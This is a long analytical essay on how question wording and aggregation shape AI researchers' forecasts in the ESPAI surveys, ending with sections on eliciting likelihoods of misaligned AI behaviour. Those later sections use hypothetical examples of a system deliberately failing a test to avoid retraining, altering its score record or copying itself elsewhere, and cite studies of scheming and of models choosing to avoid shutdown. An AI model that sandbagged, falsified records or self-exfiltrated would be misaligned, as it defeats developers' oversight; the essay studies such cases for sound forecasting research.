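ESPAI's organisers ask the timing questions in both forms, combine the answers into one curve, and report how much the answers differ between forms. Grace and colleagues explained after the 2016 survey that they averaged the two forms because earlier research had found differences between them but gave "no clear guidance" on which was more accurate.

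### From three answers to one curve

Fitted curves let the organisers combine the two question forms and compare surveys taken in different years, since "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first survey and by 2043 in the 2023 survey.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 100. Fitting a gamma curve to these three answers by least squares gives a shape parameter of 4.5 and a scale of 4.8 years.

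| Years ahead | Researcher's answer | Best-fitting gamma curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9996% |

The curve matches the first two answers and misses the third, for 100 years, by 10 percentage points, which adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the total squared error. A curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 12 years would spread the error, giving 20%, 50% and 99.8%, but its total is twice as high. Yet the first curve cuts the chance that HLMI takes more than a century from the researcher's 1 in 10 to about 1 in 270,000.

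Adamczewski found the same fault in the real fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. In the worst fits the curve matched two answers and disregarded the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point. Adamczewski's first remedy was to replace squared error with the log loss,

loss = −Σ [*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)],

where *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's. For the researcher in the table, a perfect match at 100 years would cost 0.33 and the near-certainty costs 1.25, so a fit that minimises the log loss would avoid it. The second remedy was to use flexible curves that pass through all three points. Dreksler and colleagues also abandoned gamma curves, although they had planned to use them, because two parameters generally cannot match three answers.

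These repairs matter for individuals but barely move the group's forecast, as the earlier comparison of curves showed. The next step matters more.

### Averaging people

The organisers combine responses by averaging the probabilities from the individual curves for each future year. Suppose three researchers give HLMI chances of 2%, 10% and 90% by 2050. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If their chances by 2120 are 60%, 98% and 99%, the mean is 86% and the median is 98%. The median curve starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations.

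Choosing between the mean and the median is especially difficult for FAOL. By 2080 or 2100, the individual curves form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the mean is a moderate probability that few respondents hold. The median can move from one cluster to the other after a small change in their relative sizes.

Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. Suppose two forecasters say 1% and 10%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails on the ESPAI data, because a single answer of 0% makes the group's average 0%.

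Adamczewski's preferred analysis takes medians of flexible curves and pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving the two questions equal weight. It produces quite different dates from the original method.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI alone, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
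| FAOL alone, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, while Grace and colleagues published 2116.

The pooled analysis has the narrowest range, 55 years between the 20% and 80% dates, but researchers still disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. Adamczewski recommends publishing such ranges and is very confident that they improve the analysis, but has "very low" confidence in taking medians instead of means, even though that choice greatly affects the dates.

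One practical reason to pool HLMI with FAOL is that readers tend to remember one number, and if a survey offers two, they may choose the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for either milestone; six gave only HLMI's and one gave both. Seven articles are too few to measure the habit precisely, but they suggest that the later FAOL forecast tends to be left out. Pooling is still hard to defend if respondents thought the two questions were about different events.

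### What an average over framings can achieve

Averaging many people's forecasts often works because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Grace and colleagues use this argument to defend aggregate forecasts made by people who disagree, but it does not apply to framing effects. If a question's form pushes most answers toward later dates, a larger sample only measures the distorted average more precisely. Similarly, the confidence interval around the published HLMI curve shows how much the forecast might vary with a different sample of researchers, but not with a different question.

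Averaging the two forms can still help. Treat each form's 50% date as a single guess, *a* or *b* years away, and let *x* be the true number of years. Then

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *x*)² = ½(*a* − *x*)² + ½(*b* − *x*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)².

The left side is the squared error of the midpoint. The first two terms on the right are the average squared error of someone who picks a form by tossing a coin. The midpoint's squared error is always lower than this average, by a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts. For the 2023 forecasts of 17 and 34 years, the difference is about 72 squared years.

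But the midpoint isn't always more accurate than the better framing. If HLMI arrived 10 years after the survey, the 17-year forecast would be wrong by 7 years, the midpoint (25.5 years) by 15.5 and the 34-year forecast by 24. The midpoint is the closest of the three only if HLMI takes between about 21 and 30 years. Averaging is therefore sensible for someone who can't tell which framing is better, but it discards useful information if they can.

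One objection to averaging is that the result depends on which framings the surveyors included. In 2023 the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 50% in the fixed-probability form and 30% in the fixed-year form, which average to 40% with equal weights. If the surveyors had added a second fixed-year version with similar answers and weighted all three equally, the average would have been about 37%, with no change in anyone's opinion about AI. ESPAI also has a third way to estimate the date, by projecting from past progress in each respondent's field, but the headline forecast leaves it out. There is no rule for which wordings belong in the average, so a surveyor who wanted an earlier date could get one by adding more questions of the kind that produces earlier dates.

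The natural reply is that publishing only one form is also a weighting, with 100% on that form and zero on the other. Adamczewski adds that people who object to pooling HLMI with FAOL should, to be consistent, also object to the original authors' pooling of fixed-year and fixed-probability answers. Adamczewski accepts that expert opinion this sensitive to wording might be called "undefined or unstable", but thinks that some aggregation is necessary to produce anything useful.

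The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single form of the question is neutral. It does not show that the forms should be weighted equally, but only evidence about their accuracy could justify unequal weights. Without such evidence, the average is most informative when the separate forecasts are reported with it, because a reader who sees only 24 years cannot tell that one form gave 17 and the other 34.

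### Experiments with known answers

Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two formats on quantities whose true values they could check. In the fixed-value format, which corresponds to ESPAI's fixed-year form, the experimenter names a value, such as 30 degrees, and the participant gives the chance that the temperature will be lower. In the fixed-probability format, the experimenter names a chance, and the participant gives the temperature that has that chance of being higher than the actual one.

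*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas et al., 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values. Participants' answers were more accurate and more often rose in the right order. The format was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

Studies of intervals support the same conclusion. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth, it does so only about half the time, according to research that Haran summarises in a dissertation on excessive precision. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) studied how calibration depends on the way people express their uncertainty, which psychologists call format dependence. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, then showed that people are overconfident when they produce intervals, but that this overconfidence almost disappears when they instead judge the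 probability that the same intervals contain the answer. For example, someone might offer 800 to 1,200 kilometres as a 90% interval for the length of a river, but give that range only a 60% chance if somebody else proposed it. Haran reduced overconfidence by dividing the whole range of possible values into intervals and asking for the probability of each.

In ESPAI's fixed-probability form, the years a respondent gives for a 10% and a 90% chance form an interval containing 80% of their probability. If the interval is too narrow, the 10% year is too late and the 90% year is too early. But this can't be why the HLMI forecasts differ, because the fixed-probability group's 10% year was earlier than the fixed-year group's. The median rose from 10% to 50% between 5 and 20 years in the fixed-probability form, and between 10 and 40 years in the fixed-year form. Both are fourfold increases in time,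 so the lower half of the forecast is equally wide relative to its distance, but it is twice as far away in the fixed-year form. Research on interval width is therefore little help in deciding whether 17 or 34 years is the better forecast.

More recent evidence suggests that fixed probabilities also measure forecasters' relative accuracy more consistently over time than fixed ranges do. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. In one format, participants divided 100% among five ranges. In the other, they gave the values for cumulative probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges.

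The fixed-probability format was thus better at identifying people who repeatedly forecast well, but that doesn't mean it made their forecasts more accurate. Each format had a different scoring rule, so the scores don't show which format's answers were closer to the truth. Some people also gave fixed-probability answers in an impossible order. Dividing 100% among five ranges encourages an even split, whereas respondents to ESPAI's fixed-year form give three separate cumulative probabilities.

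Grace and colleagues also cite a 2016 comparison by Wallsten and colleagues as evidence that the formats produce different answers, but they found no reason in it to prefer either format. Overall, fixed values were modestly more accurate in the experiments, mostly for quantities that people can estimate from ordinary knowledge. Only ESPAI's own forecasts can show whether that advantage extends to technology decades away.

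### The forecasts that have fallen due

Researchers answered the first ESPAI survey in May and June 2016, so the period covered by their ten-year forecasts for 32 narrow tasks ended in mid-2026. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab with ample resources could do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to.

Levermore (2023) scored the fixed-probability answers after six and a half years, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for tasks that became feasible and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. The median forecasts scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Making every date later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and making every date earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

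Ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, close to the nine or so that the fixed-probability forecasts implied. The fixed-year answers were not yet due. This is some evidence for the fixed-probability form, because the fixed-year form usually gives later dates. But the margins are small, and Levermore rounded forecasts down to the last stated probability, so a task with a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 counted as 10% between those years. Levermore also had to decide which tasks labs had achieved in public, because outsiders can't easily tell what a lab could do within a year.

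In the tables AI Impacts published, the fixed-probability group's medians include a probability at exactly ten years for 24 of the 32 tasks, so those answers can be compared with the other group's without fitting a curve.

| Chance within 10 years, fixed-probability form | Number of tasks | Average of the fixed-year medians |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% |
| 50% | 15 | 42% |
| 90% | 6 | 51% |

The forms differ most on the tasks that the fixed-probability group thought nearly certain. A simple rule says which form scores better there. If the higher forecast is *a*, the lower is *b*, and a share *f* of the tasks comes true, then

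Brier score of *a* − Brier score of *b* = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b* − 2*f*).

The higher forecast is more accurate when *f* is greater than the midpoint of the two forecasts. For forecasts of 90% and 51%, the midpoint is about 70% of the tasks.

Levermore judged that two of the six tasks had become feasible by 2023: sorting lists much longer than any in training, and answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert with internet access. The other four are harder to judge, because their exact wording matters:

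- handling phone banking as well as human operators, including one-off requests, "without annoying customers more than humans"
- beating the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, given only a video of the screen
- beating human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play
- folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee.

If at least three of these were feasible by mid-2026, the fixed-probability medians score better on the six tasks. If at most one was, the fixed-year medians score better. If two were, the result depends on which two. The fifteen tasks in the middle row also affect the comparison. The fixed-probability forecast for them is 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the difference between the groups on those tasks depends only on how accurate the fixed-year medians are.

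Headlines about AI are a poor guide to whether such milestones have been met. The 2016 survey asked when machines would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, perhaps 50,000. DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, so its victories did not meet the milestone.

### The mathematics items

The most dramatic test comes from mathematics. In 2023 the organisers added an item about long-standing unsolved problems, which their charts label "Millennium Prize". It supposes that an AI receives a list of such problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and this item reached a 50% chance only after that.

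In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with the help of the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof came more than 20 years before the forecast date. But the item rules out further human input once the AI has the list, so on a strict reading a joint proof by a person and an AI does not satisfy it.

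The 2016 survey used both forms to ask when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The fixed-probability group's median was 10 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 50% chance. The fixed-year group gave a 5% chance within 10 years and a 40% chance within 50.

To settle this item, judges would need evidence that by mid-2026 AI could regularly generate and prove its own theorems, or that a lab could have built such a system within a year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not enough, because people had posed the problem long before and one proof does not show that AI can do this regularly.

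If judges did count the theorem item as reached, both groups would have been badly surprised, since the fixed-probability group gave it a 10% chance and the other group 5%. The likelihood ratio would be 2 in favour of the fixed-probability form, which would move someone with even odds between the two forms to only 2 to 1.

### Why early arrivals do not settle calibration

When an event happens before both forecast dates, the earlier forecast is closer, even if forecasts made the same way are much too early for most other events. Similarly, a weather service that gives every day a 90% chance of rain will look better on rainy days than a rival that gives 50%. But it is well calibrated only if rain falls on nine days in ten, and checking that requires counting the dry days as well.

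The same selection affects AI milestones, because people notice when a milestone is reached but rarely notice one that hasn't been, such as a robot that still folds shirts too slowly. For the ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved by 2023, the fixed-probability medians do better at the ten-year horizon, with a Brier score of about 0.15 compared with 0.26 for the fixed-year medians. This doesn't show that the fixed-probability framing, which gives earlier dates, is more accurate, because the comparison includes only achieved tasks, for which a higher probability always scores better.

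Milestones also tend to be reached together. Progress in large language models brought many of the survey's language and programming tasks within reach at about the same time, so ten milestones reached early may amount to only one or two independent surprises. Levermore found in 2023 that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. The question form that gives earlier dates would therefore have looked more accurate if the survey had included more language tasks, and less accurate if it had included more robotics tasks.

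### How to score the two forms

A fair test would cover all 32 tasks from 2016. Judges who had not seen the forecasts would apply the exact wording to decide whether each task was feasible by June 2026, and would mark the doubtful cases. Analysts could then calculate each form's Brier score twice, once counting the doubtful tasks as successes and once as failures. If the same form scored better both times, disputes about laundry or phone banking would not matter. The analysts should also repeat the comparison leaving out each family of related tasks in turn, such as games or mathematics, to see whether a single surprise produced the result.

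The published medians are enough for a first comparison of the framings' accuracy. Individual answers would be better, because a group's median can look sensible even if most of its members are overconfident. Grace and colleagues' anonymised data from the 2022 and 2023 surveys are public, as is Adamczewski's code for analysing the 2023 answers. For each form of the question, analysts could group the forecasts by stated probability and check whether, for example, events given about 30% happened about 30% of the time.

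However, the fixed-year questions in those surveys start at ten years, so the earliest dates they cover are 2032 and 2033. Scoring them in 2026 requires guessing how each respondent's probability rises before then. For a task with a 50% chance within ten years, a straight line gives 15% after three years, while a curve that starts slowly might give 5%. The choice of curve could determine which form appears more accurate, so analysts would have to show the result under several. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues can be checked earlier because its fixed-year questions about narrow tasks included a five-year period that ended in 2024. Respondents also predicted when someone would publicly achieve each task, which is easier to verify than when the task becomes feasible.

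Before scoring the forecasts, analysts should look for respondents who misread the fixed-year form. The 2023 organisers removed answers from about 200 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for cumulative chances. Some seem to have thought the three numbers had to add up to 100%. The organisers removed answers with that total only if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who wrote 10%, 30% and 60% for HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years could have been giving the chance for each separate period, which would mean a 40% chance within 20 years and certainty within 40. Those answers would have stayed in the data and made the fixed-year forecast later than the respondent intended. Analysts can count the answers that add up to exactly 100% and check how much the gap between the forms shrinks without them.

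## What the effects predict for judging behaviour under aligned and misaligned goals

Surveyors can eventually check forecasts about laundry and StarCraft against what happens, but they may never be able to check a judgment about what an AI system would do if its goals were misaligned, because nobody can yet inspect a system and determine its goals with confidence. Since later scoring is unlikely to reveal a distortion, surveyors have to predict beforehand how a question may affect the answers. They can base these predictions on effects measured in other surveys and in laboratories, but it is uncertain how strongly each effect influences AI researchers.

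Suppose an AI system is about to take a test and finds a document saying that its developers will retrain it if it scores highly. It then gives wrong answers on purpose. A researcher puts the likelihood of this at 30% if the system's goals are misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what its developers intended, and at 1% if its goals are aligned. The likelihood ratio is 30. If the researcher gave misalignment a 10% chance beforehand, the prior odds were 1 to 9, and

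new odds = 1/9 × 30 = 3.33,

which is a probability of 77%. If the system doesn't fail on purpose, the ratio is 70/99, or 0.71, and the probability of misalignment falls only from 10% to 7%.

The smaller likelihood needs the most careful estimate. Raising the misaligned answer from 30% to 31% changes the ratio from 30 to 31, but raising the aligned answer from 1% to 2% halves the ratio to 15 and lowers the final probability from 77% to 62.5%.

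### An even split over the listed behaviours

A surveyor could ask only whether the system fails the test on purpose, which leaves two outcomes. A longer list might add that the system does its best, alters the record of its score or copies itself to another server, with "anything else" as the catch-all. Suppose every answer follows the weighted-average formula, with a weight of 0.3 on the even split over the *n* listed behaviours and 0.7 on the researcher's own estimate.

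| Behaviours listed | Answer if misaligned | Answer if aligned | Likelihood ratio | New probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimates, no pull | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 36% | 15.7% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 6.7% | 4.0 | 31% |
| 10 | 24% | 3.7% | 6.5 | 42% |

The misaligned answers look reasonable in every row, so a surveyor who checked only those would notice nothing wrong. The error is in the aligned answer, which is almost 16 times too high when the list has two entries. Longer lists reduce the error because each entry's even share is smaller, but the list would need 82 behaviours before the ratio reached 20.

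The formula also limits how strong any reported evidence can be. With two outcomes listed, someone certain that misaligned systems always fail the test on purpose and that aligned systems never do would still report probabilities of 85% and 15% for deliberate failure, a ratio of 5.7. The highest possible ratio rises to 12.7 with five outcomes and 24.3 with ten.

The weight of 0.3 is only illustrative. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, estimated the weight for four judgments by randomly varying how a question divided the possibilities. It was 0.13 for Germans forecasting inflation in a central bank survey, 0.26 for laboratory participants judging which urn a ball came from, 0.45 for Swiss football bettors, and 0.64 for the same laboratory participants estimating their chance of coming first in a group of four. With two behaviours listed, these weights would reduce the ratio of 30 to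 4.4, 2.6, 1.7 and 1.3 respectively. All but the inflation forecasters could earn more by answering accurately, so paying for accuracy evidently doesn't remove the pull.

Zihlmann chose the weighted average for its simplicity and warns that it may fail near 0% and 100%, and the aligned answer should be near 0%. The log-odds version, with the same weight of 0.3, distorts small probabilities much less. With two behaviours listed, it gives answers of about 36% and 3.9%, a ratio of 9.2, which leads to a final probability of 51%. With ten listed, the ratio rises only to 10.9 and the probability to 55%. The two formulas therefore give different estimates of how much evidence the question loses and how much of it a longer list would recover.

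Both calculations assume that respondents count the same outcomes under each supposition. Fox and Levav's card game gives a reason to doubt this. A dealer shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, gave two to the participant and kept three, so the ace had a 60% chance of being in the dealer's hand. The dealer then looked at the three cards and turned up two that were not the ace. This left the chance at 60%, because a dealer can always find two such cards. Yet participants' median answer was one in three. They had apparently ruled out the two visible cards and split the probability evenly over the three still face down.

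A researcher who supposes that a system is aligned might cross out behaviours in the same way. If the researcher crosses out two of the five listed behaviours, "alters the record of its score" and "copies itself to another server", the even share for failing on purpose rises from 20% to 33%, the aligned answer becomes 10.7%, and the ratio falls from 4.0 to 2.5. If the researcher crosses out failing on purpose instead, its even share is zero, the aligned answer is 0.7%, and the ratio is 39. The same beliefs and list could thus produce a final probability of 22% or 81%, depending on which behaviours the researcher crosses out.

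### Distortions that cancel

A distortion that multiplies both likelihoods by the same number doesn't change their ratio. If the likelihoods are 30% and 1%, a respondent who halves every probability would answer 15% and 0.5%, and the ratio would still be 30. Adding the same amount to both always brings the ratio closer to 1. A respondent who adds five percentage points would answer 35% and 6%, which reduces the ratio to 5.8 and the final probability to 39%.

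The weighted average multiplies each estimate by 0.7, which cancels in the ratio, and then adds 0.3/*n*, which doesn't. For the log-odds version, the researcher's own odds for the behaviour are 3 to 7 under misalignment and 1 to 99 under alignment, a ratio of 42.4. The formula raises this ratio to the power 0.7, giving 13.8. The even split multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the length of the list doesn't affect the ratio of the odds. A longer list still raises the ratio of the probabilities slightly, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal only when both are small.

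Other errors could push the two answers in opposite directions. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate that of common ones. If researchers make the same mistake about AI behaviour, the aligned answer will be too high and the misaligned answer too low, and both errors reduce the ratio. The parallel is loose because the participants were judging frequencies for which records exist.

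### One percent or one in ten thousand

If the researcher's real estimate for an aligned system is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the ratio rises from 30 to 3,000 and the final probability from 77% to 99.7%, even though the two estimates differ by less than one percentage point.

A survey could easily miss this difference. Under the weighted average with two behaviours listed, the aligned answer would be 15.7% in one case and 15.0% in the other, with ratios of 2.3 and 2.4. The log-odds version keeps much more of the difference, with ratios of 9.2 and 225.

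Rounding can also distort the strength of the evidence. A researcher who thinks the probability of a deliberate wrong answer under aligned goals is 1 in 10,000, but who must give a whole percentage, has to choose between 1% and 0%. Answering 1% understates the evidence for misalignment by a factor of 100, and answering 0% makes it infinite. The easy zero, which lowers forecasts for distant events, would here mean, taken literally, that one deliberate wrong answer proves misalignment.

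The method of averaging matters for the same reason. If half a group answers 1% and the other half answers 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5% and the ratio is 59, while the geometric mean is 0.1% and the ratio is 300.

Probabilities this small are realistic for AI systems. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of harmful output from 500 samples, using a method described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample from a version of the model made unsafe, where harmful answers are common, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also describes the probabilities of interest as spanning many orders of magnitude. These measurements show that a scale which stops at 1% may leave out most of the range.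 They do not supply the correct answer for an aligned AI, because they come from particular models and nobody can be sure that those models' goals are aligned.

### Dividing the misaligned hypothesis

"Misaligned" covers systems that would behave very differently. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and a schemer has an obvious motive to fail a test that would lead to retraining. A system that merely chases high scores has much less reason to, and one with a strange preference in some narrow area may have none. Suppose these three kinds would fail on purpose with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 2%. The likelihood for misaligned systems in general is then an average, weighted by how common each kind is:

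likelihood if misaligned = share₁ × 60% + share₂ × 10% + share₃ × 2%.

If the three kinds of misaligned system get equal weight, the likelihood is 24%. If the question names only schemers beside "all other misaligned systems", an even split gives half the weight to schemers and half to the other two kinds, which average 6%. The likelihood is then 33%. If the question instead names only the system with a strange preference, the likelihood is 18.5%, although beliefs about how each system would behave are the same in all three cases.

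Few people would ignore their own views completely. A researcher who thinks schemers make up 10% of misaligned systems and the other two kinds 45% each should answer 11.4%. If the researcher gave the even split a weight of 0.3, they would answer about 15% when the question names all three kinds and about 18% when it names only schemers.

These distortions are smaller than those from the list of behaviours because they affect the larger likelihood. If the likelihood under aligned goals stays at 1%, likelihoods of 18.5%, 24% and 33% under misaligned goals give final probabilities of misalignment of 67%, 73% and 79%.

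Dividing a hypothesis can also change how probable it seems. In Zihlmann's urn experiment, a computer secretly picked an urn and drew a ball from it, and 104 participants judged the chance that it had picked urn A. When the alternative was a single urn B, the average answer was 50%. When the experimenter split B into two identical urns, the average fell to 46%, although the correct answer had not changed.

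The same pull would affect the prior probability of misalignment. With a weight of 0.3, someone who believes 10% would report 22% if the options were "aligned" and "misaligned", and 29.5% if the list had one aligned option and three misaligned ones. For the researcher in the example, the higher prior partly offsets the lower likelihood ratio. A prior of 22% and a ratio of 2.3 give a final probability of 39%, which is still far below 77% but closer than the 20% obtained from an accurate prior. Someone who began above 50% would not get this offset, because the pull would lower both the prior and the ratio.

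A surveyor could instead ask directly for the probability of misalignment given the behaviour, but participants who answered such a question in the urn experiment reacted too weakly to both the evidence and the starting probabilities. On a log scale, the evidence had 66% of its proper effect and the starting probabilities had 60%. If the same held for the AI example, a likelihood ratio of 30 would count as about 9.4 and a prior of 10% as about 21%. The direct answer would then be 72%, quite close to the correct 77% only because the two errors offset each other. The likelihood ratios in the experiment were at most 7/3, so applying its results to a ratio of 30 is a large extrapolation.

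### A number of trials instead of a number of years

Surveyors could also ask about repeated tests, and the choice between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions then has a close parallel. They could name a number of tests and ask for the chance that the system fails on purpose at least once. Or they could name a chance, such as 50%, and ask how many tests it would take to reach it. If every test carries the same independent chance *p*, the answers to both questions come from one curve:

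chance within *N* tests = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Chance per test | Within 10 tests | Within 100 tests | Tests to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% | 2 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | About 6,900 |

The likelihood ratio between the first two rows is 30 for a single test, about 10 for ten tests and 1.6 for a hundred. The ratio should fall, because after a hundred tests even an aligned system with a 1% chance per test will probably have failed on purpose at least once. Knowing that there was at least one lapse therefore does little to distinguish the two rows, and knowing the number of lapses would help much more.

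Whether a gap between the two question forms would cancel depends on how analysts use the answers. Suppose people asked for a number of tests say 2 for misaligned systems and 69 for aligned ones, while people asked for chances give answers that imply 4 and 138, the same doubling found in the 2023 HLMI forecasts. The ratio of the misaligned to the aligned chance per test would then be nearly the same in both groups, about 29 in the first and 32 in the second. But the ratio for "at least once in ten tests" would be 10 in the first group and 17 in the second. The doubling stretches both curves equally along the axis that counts tests, but the chances at a fixed number of tests need not change by the same factor.

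There is little reason to expect the same doubling under both suppositions, though, because "never" is a much more natural answer for an aligned system. A researcher may believe that a properly aligned system would not fail on purpose no matter how often anyone tested it. That researcher can answer 0% when asked about a hundred tests, but has no number to give when asked how many tests it would take for the probability of deliberate failure to reach 50%. If such researchers write a large number anyway, the two forms should differ more for aligned systems than for misaligned ones.

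"Never" may be right for many misaligned systems. A likelihood of 30% could mean that every misaligned system fails on purpose in 30% of its tests, or that 30% of misaligned systems do so every time and the other 70% never do. Both beliefs give 30% for a single test. For ten tests, the first gives a 97% chance of at least one deliberate failure, while the second still gives 30% and never reaches 50% however many tests are run. Two researchers who agree about one test could therefore give very different answers about ten.

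The word "trial" hides a further ambiguity. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always makes a system misbehave and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it a hundred times has a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. Someone who picks a new prompt at random each time has a 63% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handle this by giving each query its own probability, *p*ᵢ:

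chance of at least one occurrence = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_*N*).

They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice among as many as 90,000 prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is where a forecast is most needed.

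The question therefore needs to specify the kind of prompts as well as the number of trials, *N*. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measured how often 12 models produce endless or repetitive text and found that the estimates varied substantially with both the prompts and the model. If a survey asks only about "a hundred trials", some respondents may imagine routine office work and others deliberate attempts to provoke the system. They could then give very different answers even if they agree on how the system would behave in each situation.

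Research on floods suggests that the two forms would produce different answers even if everyone imagined the same trials. A yearly flood risk of 1% amounts to 26% over 30 years. In experiments described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, more people wanted insurance when they saw the figure for the longer period. Risk can also be expressed as a waiting time, but according to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, people may think that a "10-year flood" is due if there hasn't been one for nearly ten years. Similarly, a respondent who writes "69 tests" could picture 68 uneventful tests followed by a failure, although the chance of failure is the same in every test. Neither finding shows which form would make misbehaviour seem more likely, so the only guide to the direction of the gap is the HLMI result, which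 is weak evidence.

### Supposing something one does not believe

To estimate how likely a behaviour would be under misaligned goals, a researcher who is 90% sure that a system is aligned must set that opinion aside and reason as if it were misaligned. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared supposing a fact with learning it. Sixty students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular states in the 1992 election. Those who had just seen the same outcome confirmed for another state gave an average of 64%. Those who only supposed it gave 53%, close to the 51% given by a third group who neither learned nor supposed anything.

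If respondents only partly adopt the goal they are asked to suppose, both likelihoods should move towards the probability they give the behaviour overall. For the researcher in the example, this is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%. Moving both answers halfway to 3.9% gives about 17% and 2.5%, a likelihood ratio of 6.9 and a final probability of 43%.

A second researcher who agrees about both likelihoods but gives misalignment a 50% chance would put the behaviour at 15.5% overall. On this account, the same halfway drift would produce answers of about 23% and 8%, a ratio of 2.8. People who were already worried would then report weaker evidence than people who were not, even though both groups agreed on how each kind of system behaves. An even split would affect both researchers equally.

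The drift may not be general. In two experiments with decks of cards, students answered less accurately when they supposed something was true than when they learned it was, and in one of the experiments their answers were also more extreme. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what they would think if they really believed the supposition. Some AI researchers may find it equally hard to imagine a misaligned system that hides its goals.

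### Where the accounts disagree

The main explanations of the survey effects predict different responses to simple changes in the question.

| Change to the question | Even split | Unpacking | Different meanings | No settled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split ordinary conduct into more listed behaviours | Both answers fall | Both fall if the new entries bring good conduct to mind | No change | Both may move |
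| Describe how the behaviour could come about | No change | Both rise | No change unless the description alters what counts | Both may move |
| Define "aligned" | No change | Little change | Aligned answer may move a lot | Aligned answer may move |
| Ask for "1 in X" instead of a percentage | No change | No change | No change | Small answers may fall steeply |

Two psychological effects conflict in the second row. Support theory predicts that describing the routes to an outcome makes it seem more likely. If a description doubled the support for failing on purpose under both suppositions, the answers would rise from 30% and 1% to about 46% and 2%, and the ratio between them would fall only from 30 to 23. But *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines a bias in the opposite direction. People who know that flea bites carry a 58% risk of infection judge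 the risk to be lower after reading that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on. A list of ways a misaligned system might come to fail a test could therefore raise the answer if it only describes them, but lower it if it gives each a small percentage.

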